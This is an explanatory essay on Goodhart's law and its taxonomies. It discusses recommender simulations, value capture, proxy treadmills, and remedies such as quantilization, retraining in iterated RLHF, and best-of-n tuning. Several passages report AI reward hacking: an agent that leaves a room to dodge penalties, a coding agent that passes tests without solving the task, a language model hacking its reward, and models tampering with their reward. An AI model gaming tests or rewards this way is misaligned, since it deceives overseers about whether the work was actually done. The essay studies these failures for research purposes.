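The models behind the four types all assume the goal stays the same while someone optimizes the proxy. Recommendation systems can change what their users want, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* includes a simulation of one that does.

Each item of content is a number, and so is the user's taste, which starts at 0.2. After each item, the user asks for a higher or lower number, and the algorithm adjusts the next item. Meanwhile, the user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. A constant, α, sets how strongly the original taste persists:

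taste after *t* items = (0.2α + sum of the items) / (α + *t*).

If α is 5, the first 20 items account for 80% of the user's taste. If α is 50, they account for only 29%.

An algorithm scores points for matching the user's current taste over 100 rounds. The proxy sets α = 50 and the goal sets α = 5, so the proxy underestimates how easily the user becomes addicted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 algorithms that differed only in the size of their adjustments. The correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The algorithm with the highest proxy value, 61,099, had a goal value of only 986, while the best goal value in the sample was 56,539.

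Much of this drop may come from the scoring formula. A single exact match is worth 100,000 points, more than any of these totals, so one very close match could account for most of a high score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive but say it isn't compelling evidence about real systems.

The simulation is closest to model insufficiency, a form of extremal failure, because it chooses the best of 100,000 algorithms using a proxy formula that is slightly wrong in one constant. It also isn't a case of a changing goal, because the goal is always to match the user's current taste, even as that taste changes.

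Suppose a different algorithm ignores the user's requests and shows only items at 1. If α is 5, the user's taste moves from 0.2 to 0.96 after 100 items. The algorithm is then doing well if the goal is to match the user's current taste, but badly if the goal is to match the taste the user started with.

Pursuing a proxy can also change a person's own goals. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls it *value capture* when people with rich values adopt a simplified version of them, often a number, from their surroundings. For example, a woman might buy a step counter to improve her health, come to care about the count itself, and walk on a sprained ankle to reach 10,000 steps.

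If someone who counts steps for her health comes to want steps for their own sake, her proxy and her goal become identical, so there is no failure by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition. If we still treat health as her goal, walking on a sprained ankle to add steps is an ordinary causal failure. But we would then need a reason to prefer her old goal to her new one. Someone who takes up running to lose weight may come to love running, and few people would call that a failure.

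Because Manheim and Garrabrant treat the goal as fixed, their model can't describe a regulator whose goal changes or provide a way to judge whether the change was good. Value capture therefore shows a gap in the definition of a Goodhart failure more than in the list of types.

Something similar may happen in institutions. In a commentary on John and colleagues, the independent researcher Milind Watve describes a "predatory proxy", which replaces the goal altogether. A business can check whether its sales targets produce profits, but scientific progress is hard to define, so universities and funders may come to treat papers and grants as progress. Watve argues that this has happened in research on type 2 diabetes, where funding and publication count as success even though researchers have not found a way to prevent or cure the disease. But funders who count papers may still want a cure and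 lack a better way to measure progress towards one. In that case, the proxy has not replaced their goal and is just an ordinary poor proxy.

In evolution, selection can strengthen a proxy's relationship to one possible goal and weaken its relationship to another without anyone changing their mind. If most peahens choose mates with large tails, a peahen who prefers small tails will have sons that few others choose. Her mate's tail size then predicts how many grandchildren she will have, even if it no longer indicates health. John and colleagues conclude that a proxy can fail only relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent.

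John and colleagues give artificial sweeteners as another example. Sweetness is a proxy for nutritional value, and aspartame triggers the taste receptors without supplying much energy. The proxy fails if the goal is to find energy-rich food, but a dieter who chooses aspartame to avoid calories gets what they want. John and colleagues call this *proxy appropriation*, meaning that a failure at one level serves a goal at another. It doesn't require a new type, because the mechanism is the same whoever benefits.

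### Rewards that mislead a learner

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests a separate category for rewards that mislead on the way to the right place. This category includes the AI agent, mentioned earlier, that learned to leave a room instead of crossing it.

For example, suppose an agent gets 10 points for crossing the room, and a beginner loses 3 points to collisions per attempt. A beginner who succeeds in 5% of attempts averages −2.5 points (0.5 − 3) by trying and zero by leaving. With the same number of collisions, trying scores higher than leaving only once the agent succeeds more than 30% of the time, which it can't learn to do if it always leaves. A skilled agent that succeeded in 90% of attempts and lost only one point per attempt to collisions would average 8 points.

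This failure seems to reverse the usual Goodhart pattern, in which stronger optimization makes the failure worse. A better optimizer would have found the policy worth 8 points, which is also the policy the designer wanted. The four types are meant to explain over-optimization, and this agent hasn't optimized enough.

Still, the causal type explains why the reward and the goal diverge. Leaving raises the reward from −2.5 to zero without getting the agent across the room. The causal type doesn't explain why the agent never finds the better policy. That depends on how the agent learns, and another agent with the same reward might explore more and succeed. The example combines a causal failure with a failure to search, so it doesn't require a new type of Goodhart failure.

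The post's other example, a tax that can leave people worse off after a pay rise, is further from Goodhart's law. The tax is a badly designed incentive, but it doesn't measure anything the government wants, so there is no proxy to fail.

### Short horizons and missing inventions

Smith's list of problems in public services, described earlier, includes focusing on the short term and being too rigid to innovate. Both are candidates for new types, but for different reasons.

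*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* quotes an example of short-term thinking at Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company. Bonuses for higher reported earnings encouraged executives to inflate the figures and pursue short-term gains at the expense of long-term profits. Inflating the figures is metric manipulation, but a bonus can encourage short-term thinking even when the accounts are accurate. Suppose a manager can spend 10 million on advertising that brings in 12 million this year, or on research that brings in 30 million in five years. A bonus based on this year's earnings rewards the manager for choosing the advertising.

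Future profit plays the same role here as creative work did for the teacher whose bonus depended on test results, so this is a causal failure in which another agent acts. The delay doesn't change the mechanism, but it makes the failure harder to notice because the accounts may look healthy for years.

Discouraging innovation is harder to classify. Suppose a competition judges bread by its height. Three ordinary loaves are 10, 12 and 14 centimetres high, and tasters give them 5, 6 and 7 out of ten. A baker then invents a flatbread that is 2 centimetres high and scores 9 for taste. The correlation between height and taste is 1 for the ordinary loaves, but −0.69 once the flatbread is included. The flatbread loses the competition, so the baker stops making it, and the correlation returns to 1.

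This is the reverse of an extremal failure, because selection keeps the regulator out of the region where the proxy no longer works. The competition removes the breads that would have broken the relationship between height and taste, so the judges never see it fail. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, there may be no Goodhart effect, even though the judges have lost the best bread.

In a single competition, the judges' failure is roughly regressional, like that of the basketball scout who overlooks the best player because he is only 6′3″. But another scout can still find that player. If bakers stop making flatbreads, or never invent them because they know how judges will score them, later judges have no better bread to find and no evidence that the measure is wrong. The four types describe what happens to a set of options under selection, but not how a measure affects which options people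 create, unless the new options exploit the measure.

Science may be losing ideas in this way, but the evidence is indirect. John and colleagues discuss a commentary by Kapeller and colleagues, who argue that large, established fields attract newcomers and impress evaluators, so they keep growing at the expense of more unusual work. Watve cites studies that found new papers disrupt existing research less than earlier papers did, though he notes that the studies use a proxy to measure disruption. Neither commentary shows that performance measures caused the decline, which other changes in science could also have caused.

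### Failures that escalate

Some failures lead to others. In 1902, according to John and colleagues, French officials in Hanoi paid for dead rats to reduce the rat population. When the corpses piled up, the officials paid for tails instead. People soon saw living rats without tails, and some residents bred rats to collect the money.

John and colleagues give two conditions for this kind of pressure. The regulator's use of the proxy must have consequences for agents, and there must be many ways to raise the proxy that are partly independent of the goal. Something else may keep this pressure from causing failure. For example, a sales team that makes thousands of useless phone calls to meet a target eventually threatens the company's profits, which gives managers a reason to step in.

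Agents and regulators that keep responding to each other create what John and colleagues, borrowing a term from McCoy and Haig, call a *proxy treadmill*. John and colleagues' main example is pregnancy. Mothers' bodies originally used a hormone as a sign that an embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a similar hormone, which improved their chances of survival. Over many generations, the amount that embryos produced and mothers required rose greatly. The embryos' hormone also changed so that it lasted longer in the blood.

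Each step on a treadmill can be an ordinary causal failure in which someone other than the regulator acts. When people cut off rats' tails and let the rats go, they increased the number of tails collected without reducing the number of rats. One could therefore treat the treadmill as a series of familiar failures, with a new one each time the regulator changes the measure.

But a treadmill can do harm even if the proxy stays accurate. Suppose every student pays for tutoring that raises their mark by five points, and every employer raises the required mark by five. The students get the same jobs as before, and the marks still rank them just as well, but everyone has paid for tutoring. John and colleagues give a similar example from marsupials, whose newborns race to reach their mother's teats. If all the newborns had front paws half the size, the same ones would win and all of them would save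 energy.

A single participant also cannot easily stop. When Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation on its own, other universities did not follow, students began to rank it lower, and it eventually abandoned the policy. This can happen even when everyone understands how grades work.

The treadmill is therefore the same kind of gap as overfishing. Regressional, extremal and causal failures describe how the relationship between a proxy and a goal weakens, but here the loss comes from competition over the proxy. The students' tutoring is not a Goodhart failure if the definition requires that relationship to weaken, but if wasted effort is enough, the list needs an entry for competition.

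Watve adds two more ways in which a bad measure can persist. In *proxy complementarity*, several parties benefit from inflating the same measure. For example, researchers want to publish in journals with a high impact factor, which is based on citations, and journals want citations to raise their impact factor. In *proxy exploitation*, an outside party profits from the measure, as commercial publishers do when they charge more for prestigious journals. Both categories concern who has a reason to keep a measure in use, so they can apply to any of the four types.

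### Taking an instruction too literally

Another commentary, by Ullman and Bridgers, is about people who misunderstand requests on purpose. A landlord asks a tenant to "do some weeding", and the tenant pulls up three weeds and stops. Ullman and Bridgers consider this a kind of proxy failure that John and colleagues' theory doesn't cover. The landlord's request was clear enough, and the tenant knew what it meant.

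John and colleagues reply that they prefer to limit proxies to numerical measures, which are easier to connect with mathematical work on optimization. But this limit doesn't exclude requests, because one can turn any request into a measure that equals 1 if someone literally complies and 0 if they don't. The tenant then resembles a coding agent that passes a test without solving the task, and the failure is causal.

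But that comparison works only if the landlord rewards the tenant for literal compliance, perhaps by lowering the rent. If the tenant doesn't want to weed the garden, nobody is optimizing a proxy. Ullman and Bridgers point out that adding conditions to the request would only give the tenant more loopholes to look for. The tenant's unwillingness to help is outside the definition of a Goodhart failure.

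### One mechanism instead of four

John and colleagues also question how distinct the existing types are. They describe extremal Goodhart as arguably a more general version of regressional Goodhart, for nonlinear relationships. They treat causal and adversarial Goodhart as the same mechanism, differing only in who changes the proxy. This leaves two groups, which they call *inferential* and *control* failures. They then argue that even an inferential failure becomes causal once someone acts on the mistaken inference, so their general mechanism covers all four types.

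The last step is doubtful. A scout who overestimates a tall player's ability and signs him has acted on a mistaken inference, but he hasn't changed anyone's height or skill. Height predicts ability across all players just as well as before. The scout's mistake has real consequences, but it hasn't made the measure worse the way paying for tails did in Hanoi.

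## Does the type of failure tell you which remedy will work?

Knowing the type of failure often narrows the choice of remedy. The scout who overrates tall players needs a better measure of ability, but a more accurate count of rats' tails would not have helped the officials in Hanoi who paid for them. If every type had its own remedy, that would be a good reason to keep the types apart, but in experiments that compare remedies for the same failure, the type seldom predicts which one works best.

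### What the taxonomies recommend

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives advice for each type of failure. In a regressional failure, the regulator should still choose the option with the highest proxy value, and look for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. To avoid a causal failure, the regulator should choose among existing cases instead of intervening. If that is impossible, the regulator should check that the proxy causes the goal before trying to raise the proxy.

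To avoid an extremal failure, the regulator should pick an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that the option is unlike anything seen before. One method is *quantilization*, which picks at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of taking the one with the highest proxy value. This makes any option at most ten times as likely to be picked as it would be if the regulator chose at random from all the options. If one option in a million is disastrous, the chance of picking a disastrous one is at most 1 in 100,000.

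Against adversaries, Garrabrant suggests keeping the proxy secret, though he doubts that this would work against a superintelligent one.

Krakovna and Kumar match remedies to the stage at which an error enters an AI system. If the designers wrote a flawed reward, they can make the system follow it less literally by adding randomness through quantilization, not relying on the reward in situations they did not plan for, or penalizing side effects. If the system can tamper with its reward, they can change the causal structure to remove the incentive to tamper. For example, they could score every plan with the original reward function, including plans to rewrite that function. Krakovna and Kumar have no separate remedy for adversarial failures.

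### When the advice conflicts

The advice is to keep selecting when a failure is regressional and to stop when it is extremal. In the earlier example of sampling from a disc, the boundary made no difference to the best of ten options but spoiled the best of a million, so a regulator who has tried only mild selection can't tell which advice to follow.

Even a correct diagnosis can lead to the wrong choice. The radio station's problem was purely regressional, but because luck was heavy-tailed, the station should have stopped at about the top 4% of songs. It needed to know how common extreme luck was, which it couldn't learn from the diagnosis alone.

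Garrabrant's other suggestion for dealing with adversaries conflicts with his advice on extremal failures. He proposes making the proxy so simple, and optimizing it so strongly, that adversaries have little control over the result. If the search for a plan to reach Mars considers only speed, a plan that spends even one extra day on an adversary's project ranks below the same plan without that project. But the fastest plan probably involves acceleration that would kill the passengers. Garrabrant admits this and says he doesn't think the idea is a good plan, but it is the only one he has.

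Quantilization has the opposite weakness. It avoids the most extreme plans, but a plan that wastes a day on the adversary's project may still be in the top 10%.

### Retraining on fresh feedback

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* makes a more precise prediction. It builds on the formula that the gold model's scores followed under reinforcement learning,

G = *d*(α − β ln *d*),

where *d* is the distance from the original model, the α term reflects regressional Goodhart and the β term mainly extremal Goodhart.

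Suppose developers divide the training into *k* rounds. Before each new round, they collect judgements of the current model's answers and train a new reward model on them. Each round covers a distance of *d*/*k* and adds (*d*/*k*)(α − β ln(*d*/*k*)) to the goal score. Since ln(*d*/*k*) is ln *d* − ln *k*, the total after *k* rounds is

G = *d*(α − β ln *d* + β ln *k*).

Retraining therefore adds β*d* ln *k* to the goal score. If α = 1, β = 0.3 and *d* = 10, a single round gives a goal score of about 3.1. Four rounds add 0.3 × 10 × ln 4, or about 4.2, for a total of 7.3. If the proxy score rises by 1.5 for each unit of distance, it reaches 15, while the α term reaches 10. This gap of 5, which represents regressional Goodhart, is the same for any number of rounds.

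This fits the types well. Fresh judgements cover the unfamiliar answers that training has produced, so they should reduce extrapolation errors. But the derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so it would show no change in the regressional part even if there were one. In practice, each round may also add data, which could make the reward model less noisy.

The formula also can't hold for very short rounds. With 100 rounds, it gives a goal score of 16.9, which is higher than the proxy score. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down below some minimum distance, and they call for tests of their assumptions.

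In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such a test on small language models, again using a larger reward model as the judge. In the first round, the goal score eventually fell below zero. After four rounds, each restarted from the original model, it stayed positive even at large distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after the fourth.

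Reward models trained only on the latest batch of judgements still prevented the collapse, even though that batch was no larger than the first. This suggests that retraining helped partly because the new judgements covered more relevant answers, as one would expect if the failure was extremal. Reward models trained on all the batches did better still, but this could be due to less noise, wider coverage or both.

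The type was less useful for deciding how to retrain. Calling the failure extremal would not have told developers whether to start each round from the original model or from the previous round's model. Gao and colleagues assume that distances add up across rounds, as they would if each round continued from the previous one. Wolf and colleagues found that it was safer to restart from the original model every time. When they continued from the previous round's model, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average goal score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth.

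### Stopping early

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the original model. The penalty keeps the model close to familiar answers, so it seems suited to extremal failures. Gao and colleagues found that it worked like early stopping. The goal score depended only on how far the model had moved, so the penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve of score against distance. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

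With the constants above, the curve for a single round peaks at a distance of about 10, with a goal score of 3.1. Stopping early can't improve on that peak, but by the formula four rounds of retraining can more than double it. Both are sensible remedies for an extremal failure, so you can't tell from the type which is better. Retraining also takes more work, because someone has to judge the new answers.

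A regulator who plans to stop early must still choose when to stop. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compared best-of-*n* sampling with two variants. *Soft best-of-n* picks an answer at random but favours high scores, and *best-of-Poisson* uses a random number of answers.

Their method for tuning all three, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, but not an explanation of why the two differ. For soft best-of-*n*, it searches for the setting at which proxy rank and true score have zero covariance among the answers the rule would pick. If the covariance is still positive, favouring high scores slightly more will raise the average true score.

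In one experiment, the researchers made the proxy agree with the true score except in the top 5% of answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With about 50 or more answers to choose from, a tuned soft rule beat ordinary best-of-*n* by about 10%. In another experiment, they trained reward models on judgements of which up to a quarter were deliberately wrong. Tuning again avoided the decline in the true score, and where a proxy always conflicted with the goal, the best setting gave it no weight.

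Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the average true score changes direction at most once as selection gets stronger. The theorem, which would make the best stopping point easy to find, is too general. For example, suppose answers are good in the bottom half by proxy score, bad from the 50th to the 90th percentile, good from the 90th to the 99th, and bad in the top 1%. The chance that the answer with the highest proxy score among *n* is good is then 0.5^*n* + 0.99^*n* − 0.9^*n*.

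| Answers sampled | Chance that the chosen answer is good |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 25 | 71% |
| 100 | 37% |

Someone who tried only three answers would conclude that selection does harm and would miss the best setting. The theorem does hold for best-of-*n* if the true score rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases.

Milder selection isn't always better, either. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) had a language model generate 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from tests of harmful behaviour. A safety filter removed the answers it classified as unsafe, and a reward model ranked the rest. They used a separate classifier to decide which of the chosen answers were really unsafe.

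When best-of-*n* used a reward model called Beaver to choose among answers, the share of unsafe choices rose from 9.1% with one answer to 13.4% with 256. A milder rule, which limited how strongly high scores could affect the choice, kept the share closer to 9.1%. With the same prompts, answers and filter but another reward model, Skywork, the share fell to 6.8% under best-of-*n*, and the milder rule did worse, at 8.7%.

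Nobody intervened on the answers while choosing them, so any failure was regressional or extremal. Whether milder selection helped depended on how often an unsafe answer outscored the best safe one, which happened in 11.7% of cases with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. Wachi and colleagues also point out that milder selection can't remove unsafe answers that have passed the filter, so developers need a better filter to catch those.

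### Removing the cause

Causal failures seem to have the clearest remedy. If padding an answer raises its reward without improving it, designers can penalize length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) applied such a penalty while training a small language model. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, and the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.

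The researchers think the penalty moved the pressure from one flaw to another. Dropping caveats shortens an answer and may also raise its reward, because reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the model may also have left out reasoning that helped it answer correctly. Training without the penalty had not reduced accuracy or raised confidence, so the experiment shows that a remedy can cause new problems, not that it failed to fix an existing problem with accuracy.

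Lamparth and colleagues also prove that the outcome can depend on the model the designers start with. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, goal, correction and test data, and differ only in the starting model. In the first, the correction works as intended. In the second, it improves the outcome but increases a different bias. In the third, the new bias cancels or outweighs any benefit, and in the fourth, the correction goes too far. Designers therefore can't predict which will happen from a diagnosis based on the reward model and the test data. They have to apply the correction and examine the resulting answers, including features they were not trying to change.

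*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides better evidence for the causal advice. It tests four remedies on a language model that had learned to hack its reward, and all four brought the rate of hacking below 20%. Changing the prompt worked faster than penalizing hacks, but the model's performance on the real task recovered with the penalties and not with the prompts. This is roughly what we would expect from Krakovna and Kumar's advice, since a penalty removes the incentive to hack and a prompt leaves it in place.

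The fourth remedy was to filter the training data before reinforcement learning began. Hacking then stayed near zero, and real performance was good. Neither Garrabrant nor Krakovna and Kumar recommend filtering for causal failures. All four remedies require some way to recognize hacking or measure real performance, so a developer's choice may depend more on what they can detect than on the type of failure.

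### Devices for measuring people

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* describes ways to design measures for schools, companies and public services. Manheim groups the problems with measures as irrelevant data, weak correlations, bad incentives, and unclear or conflicting goals. He does not match his design methods to the four types of Goodhart failure, so the table gives one possible match.

| Device | Type it mainly addresses | Problem it can cause |
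|---|---|---|
| Using several measures | Regressional, and some causal failures | People may not know what to focus on |
| Keeping the measure secret | Adversarial | People may not know how to improve |
| Randomizing the measure | Adversarial | Luck affects the result |
| Choosing the measure afterwards | Adversarial | The person choosing can cheat |
| Setting a limit instead of maximizing | Extremal | The limit becomes a target |

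*Several measures* can reduce noise. If a goal and the error in one test each have a variance of 1, the regressional formula multiplies the score by one half. Averaging two tests with independent errors halves the error variance, so the multiplier rises to two thirds. Extra measures also help when one measure draws effort away from other parts of the goal. If a school's rating depends only on reading and arithmetic, adding even a rough measure of time spent on art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it. But testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat on all the tests.

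*Secrecy* makes it harder for people to game a measure, but doesn't correct the regulator's own mistakes. An employer who keeps a noisy test secret will still hire applicants who scored well by luck. People also gradually work out the measure by seeing who gets rewarded, so secrecy works best for measures that the regulator uses once and then replaces, such as exam questions.

*Randomization* makes gaming less effective. Suppose the government rates a school on one of five subjects, drawn at random at the end of the year. Drilling pupils for one test might raise that score by 10 points, but it would raise the school's expected rating by only 2. Better teaching that raises all five scores by 10 would still raise the expected rating by 10. However, schools that happen to be strong in the chosen subject will get higher ratings, so a government that rewards the highest-rated schools will partly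 be rewarding luck. Randomization therefore reduces an adversarial failure but makes a regressional one worse.

*Choosing the measure afterwards* lets the regulator drop any measure that people have gamed, and the prospect of this discourages gaming. But the regulator can also choose a measure to justify a decision already made. Manheim suggests letting an uninvolved third party choose, or allowing changes only to the weights of measures announced in advance.

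*Setting a limit* reduces the pressure to reach extreme values. A salesperson who gets a bonus for meeting a fixed target has less reason to pester customers than one who earns more for every sale. But people may still cheat to reach the target, as some English ambulance services did when they "corrected" their response times. Limits can also backfire. Manheim cites a cap on airline crews' working hours. Airlines began to schedule crews as close to the cap as they could, so some crews may have become more tired than before.

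Manheim's last resort is to stop rewarding the measure and use it only to find problems. For example, a manager could use performance figures to pair struggling employees with mentors rather than to set bonuses. This removes the motive for gaming only as long as nothing else depends on the measure. Doctors developed psychiatric diagnoses to guide treatment, but American insurers also use them to decide what to pay for. Manheim says a clinician might record panic disorder instead of generalized anxiety disorder because the patient's insurance covers treatment only for the first.
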